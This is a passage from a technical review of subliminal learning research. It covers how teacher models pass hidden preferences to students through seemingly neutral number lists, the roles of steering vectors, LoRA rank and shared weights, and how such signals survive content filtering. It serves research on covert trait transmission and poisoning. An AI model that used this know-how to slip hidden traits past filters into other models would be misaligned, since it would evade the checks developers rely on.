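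According to the formula, the strength of transfer should also depend on the number of auxiliary outputs. The product $MM^{\mathsf T}$ contains $W_h^{\mathsf T}W_h$, whose rank cannot exceed that number, so with few outputs, most of what the teacher learned should not reach the student. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply as they added auxiliary outputs, then levelled off between five and ten outputs and never exceeded about 83%.

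This limit applies to each noise image, and the contributions of many images add up. Brockers and colleagues trained students with a single auxiliary output and a very large supply of noise images, and these students reached 82.9% accuracy. When they used only 1,000 noise images per epoch, accuracy levelled off at about 29% no matter how many auxiliary outputs they added.

Li and colleagues found something similar in the Qwen model. They trained students to match the teacher's final-layer activations at a random subset of the 3,584 coordinates, instead of matching auxiliary outputs. Matching one coordinate gave a "cat" rate of about 6%, but matching two to five gave 50% to 63%. With 500 coordinates, the rate was about 88%, close to the teacher's 90.1%.

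The choice of input also matters, because nothing transfers if the kernel is zero. In the digit experiment, uniform and Gaussian noise worked best, real digits worked less well, and scrambled digits and a constant image did worse still or failed. Li and colleagues say this is because noise excites all directions in the hidden layer, whereas structured images produce updates that barely affect the task.

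That explanation is not fully convincing for real digits, because an update made for one digit should affect other digits more than an update made for noise does. The variety of the inputs may matter more than their overlap with the task, as in the worked example, where a second input determined the remaining weights. The best kind of noise also depends on the architecture. For convolutional students, Brockers and colleagues used noise with smooth spatial patterns, because independent random pixels do not reliably activate convolutional features.

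Li and colleagues also compared types of input in the Qwen model. The "cat" rate was 90.8% when the teacher had continued number lists, 63.1% when it had responded to random English words, and 34.3% when it had answered medical questions. They see this as further evidence that varied, unstructured inputs transfer the trait better. But they drew the medical questions from a pool of only 30, so the conditions also differed in the number of distinct prompts.

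### From one step to many

In practice, students take hundreds or thousands of training steps. After the first step, the student is no longer at the starting point it shared with the teacher, so the theorem does not determine the direction of the next step.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured gradient alignment in the digit experiment. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 units and only three auxiliary outputs. At each of roughly 300 steps, they computed the gradients of the imitation loss and the digit-classification loss at the student's current weights. A positive inner product of the two gradients means that a small step to improve imitation also improves classification.

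Over 100 seeds, the students reached an average accuracy of 55%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the gradients was only 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as this network has weights (about 270,000) would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude, and it would be negative half the time. The alignment was therefore very weak but too consistent to be due to chance.

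To test whether this weak alignment causes the transfer, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the inner product was positive, they subtracted from the imitation gradient its component along the classification gradient:

$$\tilde g_{\text{imit}} = g_{\text{imit}} - \frac{g_{\text{imit}} \cdot g_{\text{class}}}{\|g_{\text{class}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{class}}$$

Accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, which is chance, while the imitation loss followed almost the same curve as before. So two students can match their teacher equally well on the training data even though only one has picked up the teacher's ability.

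The intervention removes only the components that help classification and keeps those that harm it, which may be why the classification loss rose during training instead of staying level. It still shows that the small aligned component was necessary for the transfer in this network.

Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, which penalizes the student for moving away from the starting model's outputs and gradually removes the penalty after the first epoch. This reduced the early alignment but did not stop the transfer, and the students still reached 49%.

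Li and colleagues explain the weak but persistent alignment by splitting the student's update into three parts. The first has the positive semidefinite form at every step. The second comes from changes in the network's derivatives since the teacher was trained, and the third from what the teacher learned about other digits. They argue that the last two behave like noise and average out, while the first accumulates. This fits their measurements, in which the student's class outputs kept moving in the helpful direction over 1,500 steps with a shared start and showed almost no such movement without one. They assume but do not prove that the last two parts average out.

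In language models, repeated steps can recover much more of the teacher's displacement than the first step does. Chen and colleagues studied a simplified case in which the teacher differs from its base only by one steering vector, and the student learns a vector of its own. The student's first gradient was poorly aligned with the teacher's vector, because $J^{\mathsf T}\Lambda J$ amplifies the directions that strongly affect the number lists and shrinks the rest. As training continues, the stronger directions stop changing once they match, and the weaker ones catch up. In a direction where the averaged matrix has strength $\lambda$, the share of the teacher's component recovered after $k$ steps is approximately

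$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

After 10,000 training steps on soft labels from 500 number sequences, the student had recovered 99% of the teacher's component in the strongest group of directions and 77% in the weakest.

That experiment gave the student the teacher's full probabilities, but in the owl experiment the student sees only the numbers the teacher wrote. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* treats transfer through full probabilities as expected and transfer through sampled tokens as the puzzle. Averaged over samples, a sampled token gives the same gradient as the full probabilities and the one-step result still holds, which partly explains the transfer. The remaining difference is sampling noise. Chen and colleagues found that this noise hardly affected the direction of the first gradient once the dataset was large, but that repeated steps amplified it in the weaker directions.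 With sampled tokens, students stayed well short of the teacher's vector even after training on tens of thousands of sequences.

### Where the guarantee stops

The derivation treats the network as linear around the shared start, which is accurate only if the teacher has not moved far. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested this in the digit experiment by raising the teacher's learning rate, which moved the teacher further from the start. The student's accuracy first rose, because a teacher that has learned more produces a clearer signal. It then fell, even though teacher and student still had the same initial weights. Their explanation is that once the teacher has moved far enough, many different weight changes can produce similar auxiliary outputs, so the student can match them without following the teacher.

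An inner product that is never negative can still be zero or very small. Zhang and Chen show this with a base network they trained to classify both digits and pictures of clothing. They made a teacher by training the base further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the same base and learned to match the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. They then compared how often the student and the teacher each confused trousers and sandals.

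A network with four hidden units picked up about 41% of the teacher's error rate, though with a standard error of 16 points. Wider versions picked up less, and two small convolutional networks picked up essentially none. A simulated quantum neural network (a quantum circuit with adjustable settings) picked up 95%.

To explain the differences, Zhang and Chen estimated how much of the relevant part of the teacher's displacement a student could reconstruct from the digit outputs. The estimate was 0.11 for the four-unit network, 0.73 for the quantum network and nearly zero for the convolutional ones. In the worked example it would be 0.5, because a student that starts at $(0,0)$ has covered half the distance on $(1,0)$ once it matches the teacher on $(1,1)$, and it can learn nothing more from $(1,1)$. The estimate ranks the architectures correctly but is well below the transfer observed in the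 four-unit network. A shared base is therefore not enough for a trait to pass, because the outputs the student imitates must also reflect the change that produced the trait.

Transfer can also fail in very wide networks. Brockers and colleagues varied the width of the last hidden layer while keeping the student's initial weights identical to the teacher's. As the layer widened, the teacher's accuracy stayed high, but the student's rose and then collapsed. Most of the collapse came from noisy gradients, which made the student's auxiliary output layer drift away from the teacher's. Freezing that layer made accuracy fall much more slowly.

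The choice of optimizer matters because the theorem assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradients, which can turn a positive inner product with $D$ into a negative one. The digit students of Li and colleagues and of Kitkana and Arora still learned with Adam. Blank and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues' digit students learned with various optimizers, and even after one step of plain gradient descent.

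In language models, Blank and colleagues found transfer with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, the method the theorem describes. They traced the failure to a small share of weights whose very large gradients dominated each update. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with plain gradient descent in Pythia-160M, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but they needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. The failure therefore seems to depend on the model and the training settings.

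The theorem does not directly cover the best-known version of the owl experiment, in which the teacher is only given an instruction. Its weights are still those of the base model, so $D$ is zero. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer from teachers that had acquired the preference through fine-tuning, and the theorem can apply to those. For the instructed teacher, the relevant displacement has to be in its activations, and Blank and colleagues found that a single steering vector reproduces much of the instruction's effect.

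## What is passed on inside a language model when teacher and student share a base?

The instruction "You love cats" changes a teacher's activations but not its weights, and the changed activations alter the numbers the teacher writes. Researchers disagree about what the student reconstructs from these numbers and how much the result depends on how they train the student.

### A steering vector in both models

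Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns the direction in which the instruction shifts the teacher's activations. They put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation and sets the model's behaviour. At a given layer, they extract one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

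$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request for numbers, $s$ is the system prompt, and $h$ is the activation at the marker that opens the model's reply. The first vector is the effect of changing the prompt with the weights fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights with the prompt fixed. The definitions alone don't imply that the two vectors match.

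In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student's shift aligned with $v_{\text{teacher}}$. The students were rank-8 LoRA models trained on 10,000 number lists. The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, it stayed near 0.1. Some of the match could come from changes common to every trait, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the average over all traits. After this, student and teacher vectors for the same trait still matched closely, and those for different traits were mostly near perpendicular.

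They then added and removed the vectors to test whether they cause the transfer:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Teacher writes numbers with the instruction, but without $v_{\text{teacher}}$ | The student acquires almost none of the preference |
| Teacher writes numbers with $v_{\text{teacher}}$ added and no instruction | The student acquires the preference |
| Add $v_{\text{student}}$ to the base model | The base expresses the preference much more often |
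| Reset the student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the base's values | The student loses over half of the preference |

The results were similar for a teacher that had learned to prefer cats from 400 question-and-answer pairs, although transfer was weaker. Its student chose cats 19.2% of the time after nine epochs. Adding the student's vector to the base reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it, so the vector accounts for much of the transfer but not all of it.

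The student can learn the vector in training because the vector helps to predict the numbers. On the cat teacher's lists, the base model's average loss per token was 0.727. Adding half of $v_{\text{teacher}}$ lowered it to 0.682, and restoring the full instruction lowered it to 0.586. The student never sees the instruction, but learning the vector is one way for it to get about a third of the same reduction in loss.

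A student can learn its teacher's steering vector even when the vector has no particular meaning. When Blank and colleagues steered a teacher with a random vector, the student learned that vector, with no visible change in its preferences. A trait appears in the student only if the vector can produce that trait. They tested this on 16 animals by adding each $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to the base model and recording how often it chose the animal. This rate correlated at 0.752 with how often the student chose the animal after training on numbers. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never produced the preference, and the students did not acquire it either. Part of the correlation may reflect how readily the model names each animal, whatever is influencing it.

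The account covers only language models. In the digit experiment, Blank and colleagues trained only the constants added at each layer of the student, the nearest equivalent of a steering vector. The student's accuracy stayed near 10%, so the digit student must learn something more complicated.

### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

Hadley and Gultepe came to a different conclusion in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They compared students of prompted teachers, which had a system prompt, with students of steered teachers, which had a vector added at one layer. Both kinds of student acquired the teacher's preference. In the students of steered teachers, fine-tuning shifted the activations along the teacher's vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the vector was added. The students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, only a slight similarity near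 the output.

The two teams measured different things:

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main tests | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Number lists per student | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Vector for "cat" | Activations on number requests with the cat instruction, minus those with a neutral one | Activations on "Tell me about cat", minus the average over 55 animals |
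| Layers of that vector | A separate vector for each layer | One layer, compared with the student's shift at every layer |
| Where they measured the student's shift | The marker that opens the reply | Averaged over the numbers in the reply |

The choice of vector probably explains much of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe's vector represents cats as a topic, while Blank and colleagues' represents whatever an instruction to love cats changes in a model that is about to write numbers. That change may have little to do with the topic, so a student could match Blank and colleagues' vector without matching Hadley and Gultepe's. This may also explain why Blank and colleagues found that gradients on a prompted teacher's numbers pointed slightly along the teacher's vector, whereas Hadley and Gultepe found no usable sign of the animal in such gradients.

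A second experiment by Hadley and Gultepe is harder to explain away because it uses no reference vector. They froze the model and trained a single vector, added at one layer, to predict the number lists. The vector produced a stronger preference than LoRA did when trained on a steered teacher's lists, but no reliable preference when trained on a prompted teacher's lists.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found the same limit. They train a vector that makes a model favour a chosen word or phrase, add it across a band of the teacher's layers, and have the teacher write numbers. They can then train a new vector on the numbers alone, and it has high cosine similarity to the original. In preliminary tests, this recovery failed when the teacher was prompted instead of steered.

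Their experiments give the clearest evidence that a student can learn a vector. When they moved the band of layers where they added the vector to the teacher, the largest shift in the student moved with it. When they subtracted the vector instead, the student's shift generally reversed. The method also raised the probability that students gave to whole sentences, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", although it stayed low. But the experimenters built the steered teacher to differ from its base by a single vector, so these results can't show what a prompted teacher passes on.

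A system prompt changes the activations differently at each position and changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so a single constant vector can only approximate its effect. The approximation seems good enough to cause much of the transfer in Qwen, but not good enough for training to find it when the student can learn only a constant vector. Measuring Blank and colleagues' vectors in Hadley and Gultepe's students would help settle how much the two sets of findings really conflict.

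### Which numbers carry the signal?

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier explanation, that particular numbers carry the signal. A language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations, so the output vectors of different tokens must overlap, and raising the probability of one token can raise that of an unrelated one. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled. On this account, a teacher that favors owls writes "087" slightly more often, the student learns to give "087" a higher probability, and the probability of "owl" rises too.

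To find an animal's entangled number, researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to love the animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number with the highest probability among the possible answers. In the reverse direction, the system prompt "You love the number 23" raised the model's preference for cats from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning, and the two methods shared several successes and failures. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's lists than in the others.

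These results leave the proposed mechanism largely untested. Readers of the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out that nobody had measured whether the output vectors of "owl" and "087" overlap. One added that vectors spread evenly through thousands of dimensions would barely overlap, so the size of the vocabulary alone does not explain strong entanglement. Another noted that shuffling the numbers greatly weakens transfer, even though their frequencies stay the same. Prompting a model with a number also differs from training it to write that number, because a number in a prompt enters the model as input.

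Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, tested more directly whether entangled numbers carry the trait. They removed these numbers from the lists, and the trait still passed to the student. It also passed when teachers chose the most probable token every time, which prevents unlikely numbers from slipping in by chance. Zur and colleagues' own test had suggested that unlikely tokens play a partial role. When they barred tokens with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. Blank and colleagues add that a student that loves cats never names cats as its *least* favourite animal, which it might do if training had simply made the word "cat" more likely.

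Schrodi and colleagues instead trace the signal to divergence tokens. They take a list from a teacher that loves cats and check, at each position, whether teachers that love other animals would have chosen the same token. The divergence tokens are those where the teachers differ, roughly 5% to 18% of the total. A student whose loss covers only these tokens still acquires the trait, while one whose loss covers only the others acquires little or none of it.

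A slight internal change affects a model's output probabilities mainly where the model was close to undecided. Suppose a trait raises the logit of one digit by 0.1 relative to its only alternative. If the model was evenly split between the two, the digit's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%. If the model already gave the digit 99%, its probability rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

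Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not what the student does with it. The finding is compatible with a steering vector, since a vector would most affect close choices between tokens. Schrodi and colleagues also found that training a single early layer was enough for transfer, so the later layers must turn that early change into a preference. The signal is easy to disturb. Rewording the prompts mostly suppressed it, even when the biased teacher did the rewording. Mixing lists from a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher with the same preference also mostly suppressed it.

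### Does the link between numbers and animals mean anything?

A model with a preference for cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Blank and colleagues tried to rule out such links by having another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flag suspicious number lists. Its instructions gave examples such as 9, 18 (the hours a cat sleeps) and 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII. The preference still passed to the student through the remaining lists, but a filter can miss faint associations.

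Hadley and Gultepe looked for an answer in the weights. To each weight matrix $W$ they added random noise in proportion to the spread of its entries:

$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma\,\mathrm{std}(W)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

They set $\sigma$ to 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama, the strongest noise at which each model could still follow instructions. In Llama, they had to leave the attention weights unchanged. They then used the same noisy copy as the base for both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should weaken the transfer if the transfer relies on associations the model has learned, and strengthen it if the transfer relies on accidental connections in the weights.

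Noise strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, over ten random seeds, but barely changed the models' preferences before training. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the teacher turns an instruction into numbers almost as a random network would. Instructions as similar as loving lions and loving tigers may not produce similar lists of numbers. The student can recover the right animal from the numbers only because it has the same accidental connections as the teacher.

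The experiment supports this view but does not prove it. Noise might also make a model less certain about its next digit, so that an instruction could more easily change which digit it picks. Hadley and Gultepe ran only one version of the test and did not give the teacher and student different noise. If accidental connections cause the transfer, different noise should weaken it. If a general loss of certainty is the cause, noise might strengthen the transfer whether or not it matches.

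*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) offers some support for this from toy models. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap. In two versions of the experiment, suppressing superposition also suppressed subliminal learning, and more superposition made subliminal learning more effective. Such overlap would be one source of accidental connections, and it could arise anywhere in the network, not only among the output vectors that Zur and colleagues considered.

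### How much depends on the training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect owes more to the way researchers fine-tune the student than to anything general about distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students at a range of LoRA ranks. The table shows how often the students' answers contained the teacher's animal, in per cent:

| Animal | Base model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
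|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 29.3 |

Transfer was generally strongest at an intermediate rank, which varied by animal, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. Some animals had seemed impossible to transfer because the earlier open-model experiments mostly used rank 8, but they did transfer at a higher rank.

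The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and a helpful assistant. Nief and colleagues replaced this with a version about ChatGPT and OpenAI, or with nothing, during training, testing or both. These are the results for wolves at rank 32:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
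|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A student trained with the Qwen prompt chose wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt and 12.9% without a system prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. The 12.9% may not be transfer but how often this model chooses wolves without a system prompt, since the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same when tested without one. Using the same prompt in training and testing does not guarantee transfer, as the ChatGPT prompt worked extremely well for wolves but failed for cats and owls.

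To find out where the student stores the preference, Nief and colleagues switched its LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, while everywhere else combined recovered very little. The addition to the early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, was enough to recover the effect. When the researchers trained students with an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the formatting markers that every conversation contains.

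These findings fit a modified version of the steering-vector account. At ranks below 64, Nief and colleagues could keep only the strongest component of the LoRA change in each matrix and still recover most of the preference. Such a component has the form $b\,a^{\mathsf T}$, so for an incoming activation $h$ it adds

$$b\,(a \cdot h)$$

The direction $b$ is always the same, but the amount depends on $h$ and can be large at "Qwen" and near zero elsewhere. A steering vector triggered this way would be harder to find by training one constant vector, which might help explain Hadley and Gultepe's failure with prompted teachers. The trigger seems to be separate from the signal. When Nief and colleagues copied the student's early feed-forward outputs into the base model under the ChatGPT prompt, the preference appeared there too.

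The claim about rank has not held up as well. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks, but lower ranks need larger learning rates under their LoRA scaling. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, tuned the rate for each rank on the same Qwen model and discarded students that became incoherent. Low ranks then transferred the preference well, and the inverted U disappeared. With 10,000 lists, rank 256 and full fine-tuning still failed at every learning rate. With 250,000 lists, transfer worked at every LoRA rank Feng tried, and full fine-tuning came close to matching LoRA as the number of lists approached a million.

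Adding new lists worked better than repeating old ones. Forty passes through 10,000 lists helped the high ranks, but not as much as two passes through 25,800. Chen and colleagues found that repeated training steps amplify sampling noise, which is a likely reason for the difference. With 500 lists, the error in their student's vector was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. With more samples, the error began rising later, and new answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as answers to new prompts. Chen and colleagues studied only steered teachers, so this explanation may not fully apply to Feng's students.

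Feng also found that failures can be partly due to how the preference is measured. For about a thousand steps in one run with full fine-tuning, the sampled answers showed no preference, although the probability of "cat" was rising smoothly throughout. The sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, so the preference did not appear in the answers until it was fairly strong.

Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer from steered teachers with full fine-tuning, using only 10,000 lists. They also obtained it with plain gradient descent, at learning rates about 300 to 5,000 times those they used for Adam. Blank and colleagues had found that plain gradient descent did not work. Nief and colleagues report that it also works for prompted teachers, but Blank and colleagues tried the same settings and could not reproduce the result. Transfer therefore requires neither LoRA nor Adam, though both make it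 much easier to obtain.

The differences between models are still puzzling. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, while some of Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 8B students chose the teacher's animal nearly every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and half the learning rate. Feng's results suggest that either difference could matter, but nobody has compared the two setups directly.

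### What the shared weights contribute

According to the steering-vector account, a single vector changes which animal the model prefers and also slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns the vector from its effect on the numbers and acquires the preference as a result. The shared weights matter because they give the vector the same two effects in both models.

Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using ten traits. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured whether this helped it predict numbers written by a model with the same trait. Steering reliably helped each model predict its own numbers. But steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written with that trait. Learning its own cat vector would therefore not reduce an OLMo student's training loss on Qwen's lists. For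 two OLMo models with a common base, one trained to answer directly and one to reason first, steering did help each predict the other's numbers, though less than its own.

Hadley and Gultepe's account explains why the side effects on numbers would be specific to a model. If these effects come from accidental connections, there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share them, even if both have learned the same facts about cats. The token-entanglement account is a narrower version of this idea, in which the accidental connection is the overlap between output vectors.

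For divergence tokens, the shared weights would determine the positions where the top choices are almost equally likely. A student with the teacher's base has these near-ties at the same positions as the teacher, and a small internal change can shift both models towards the same token. A different model may strongly favor one token at those positions, or lean towards other digits because its weights differ. This would also explain why mixing in another model's numbers usually suppresses the trait.

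Nief and colleagues' results limit all of these accounts. Their students always started from the teacher's weights, yet transfer ranged from none to almost complete as the rank and prompt changed. The shared base lets the student fit the numbers by acquiring the preference, but the student can also fit them in other ways, such as by learning the digit frequencies directly. The training method influences which solution it finds.

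Nearly all the students in these experiments started from exactly the weights their teacher used. Blank and colleagues also took some students with different starting weights and trained them on a prompted teacher's numbers. They paired Qwen with OLMo in both directions, and a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with Qwen2.5 students of other sizes. None of these students clearly acquired the preference, but they differed from their teachers in both their initial random weights and their pretraining, so the failures do not show which difference matters. Pretraining could itself create many of the accidental connections.

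## Is a shared starting point necessary for hidden traits to pass?

The belief that hidden traits cannot pass between models with different starting weights is based on failed experiments, such as those in which Blank and colleagues paired Qwen with OLMo. Cloud and colleagues' theorem does not prove that such transfer is impossible, and an experiment that fails with one set of training settings might succeed with another.

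Tang and colleagues ran separate comparisons for random seed, pretraining data order, pretraining text, model size and architecture, and tried many training settings for each pair of models. A preference for an animal passed from teacher to student in every condition, so the two models need not share any of these. But when the student learned from numbers the teacher had written, far more of the preference passed between models with the same trained base.

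### Measuring a weak effect

Pythia models aren't trained to answer questions, so Tang and colleagues gave them unfinished sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" and measured the probability that the next word was a given animal, such as "dog". They averaged this over 50 sentences kept out of training. Before fine-tuning, the 160M models gave each of the chosen animals a probability between about 0.1% and 1.2%.

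Each teacher was a base model fine-tuned on 50 similar sentences that ended with the chosen animal's name. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of its continuations. Each student had a control trained with the same settings on numbers from the teacher's base model before fine-tuning.

To separate the effect of initial weights from that of data order, Tang and colleagues used variants of Pythia-160M that share its initial weights but were trained on the same text in a different order, and variants that differ in both. For pairs with different initial weights and the same order, they retrained models themselves, because the released "weight-seed" variants all had Pythia-160M's initial weights. The OLMo comparisons used 1B models pretrained on three different text collections.

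Most pairs had ten teachers and between 30 and 56 sets of student settings. Many cross-model students gained little or no preference for the animal, so an average could hide the ones that did. Tang and colleagues therefore counted exceedances, which are students that give the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair, including controls with different settings. If the highest of 30 controls reaches 2%, a student at 1.9% does not count, even if its own matched control is at 0.5%.

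Some students would beat every control by luck. To estimate how many, they grouped each control with the students trained with the same settings, picked one run from each group at random to be relabelled as the control, and counted again. They did this 20,000 times. For Pythia pairs that shared neither seed nor data order, 95% of the shuffles gave at most 586 exceedances, while the real count was 5,010. The real counts were also far above chance in every other row of this table:

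| Teacher and student | Runs | Beat every control | Median gain of those runs | 95th percentile of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 6,000 | 97% | 35.3 points | 86.1 |
| Pythia, same seed, different data order | 12,120 | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Pythia, different seed, same data order | 6,000 | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 26,879 | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| OLMo, same model | 1,050 | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
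| OLMo, same seed, different text | 2,100 | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| OLMo, different seed, same text | 1,050 | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 2,100 | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 9,600 | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 5,520 | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

The gain is the student's probability for the animal minus its matched control's, in percentage points. Both gain columns cover only the runs that beat every control, so the 0.8 points for unrelated Pythia models is the median among the 19% of runs that succeeded. A typical run between such models gained less. The percentages of successful runs are not strictly comparable, because the best of 56 controls will usually be higher than the best of 30.

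The Pythia rows also combine results for four animals. For dogs alone, the medians are 49.0, 10.4, 3.3 and 5.6 points, so the successful students that shared nothing gained more than those that shared only the data order. The averages for these two conditions over all runs, including failures, did not differ significantly. Sharing only the data order therefore has no visible benefit.

These figures also help explain the earlier failures. Between Pythia and OLMo, one run in seven succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A researcher who trained a few students with one set of settings and counted how often they named the animal could easily have seen no effect. But Blank and colleagues used larger chat models with prompted teachers, so their result may also have other causes.

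### The seed explains little of the advantage

In Pythia, a shared seed helped. Averaged over all dog runs, students with the teacher's own base gained 45.4 points more than students that shared neither seed nor data order, and 37.9 points more than students that shared only the seed. The shared seed thus accounts for about a sixth of the advantage of a shared base. In OLMo, a shared seed had no detectable benefit, and the three conditions with different models did not differ significantly.

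Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M on different hardware, using the original seed, data order, text and training software version. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models that shared a seed but not a data order. Small numerical differences had probably grown during training, as they did in Kwok and colleagues' twin networks. Repeating the training recipe, including the seed, was not enough to recreate the advantage of starting from the same trained weights.

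How much a shared base helps depends on how long the student trains. When student and teacher shared a base, transfer in Pythia peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the number lists and then declined, whereas transfer between different models was still rising after 20 passes. The table shows students at the end of training, so it understates how far ahead the same-base students were earlier. When students trained on the same teacher's numbers, the one that shared the teacher's base stayed ahead throughout training in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons. In the other two Pythia comparisons, students built on a different model eventually overtook it.

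### Damage to language modelling

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Tang and colleagues measured such damage in a test of optimizers where student and teacher shared a base. After 20 passes, loss on ordinary text had risen by about 1 to 4 nats in the students that acquired the preference. An increase of that size multiplies perplexity by about 2.7 to 55, so some of these students would have been useless as language models.

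The damage does not explain the preference, because controls also deteriorated but did not come to favour the animal. When the dog preference passed into Pythia-160M from other models, the probability of "dog" rose by 4.2 points, while no other tested animal's probability rose by more than 0.1. Transfer in Pythia was also detectable after much shorter training, and in OLMo the same procedure barely affected language modelling. But the largest Pythia figures may not carry over to practical distillation, because a developer would discard a student whose general ability had collapsed.

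### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities. The teachers in these experiments acquired their preference from about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing, for example, that bears are popular. The control students learned from placebo teachers, which had trained on similar documents without animals.

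Tang and colleagues tested bear and lion preferences on all 100 ordered pairs of ten Pythia-160M models. Every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, and students that shared the teacher's base had no consistent advantage. They then tried 30 pairs of different models that varied in size or family, including Pythia with AMD-OLMo-1B and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. The bear preference passed in 26 of the 30 pairs, and in 13 the student acquired a stronger preference than from a teacher built on its own base. For instance, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B each acquired a preference about 30 points stronger from AMD-OLMo-1B than from a same-model teacher.

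This kind of transfer also needs little distinct text. In a related set-up, using a few hundred passages many times each gave about 90% of the effect of using 20,000 distinct passages.

However, the preference is much less hidden here than in a list of numbers. A filter removes text that mentions bears, but the loss still includes the probability the teacher gives to "bear" as the next word. To copy this probability, a student needs to share the teacher's vocabulary but not its weights. Students did learn to write about the animals. The filter discarded about a quarter of their continuations, a share that grew during training, compared with one in 25 of the controls'.

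### Removing the animal words from the loss

To see how much of the transfer came from the animal words, Tang and colleagues used a version of the loss that covers only the teacher's $K$ most probable tokens at each position. If $t_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $p_i$ the student's, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for a token in this set is

$$\Big(\sum_{v \in S_K} t_v\Big)\, p_i - t_i$$

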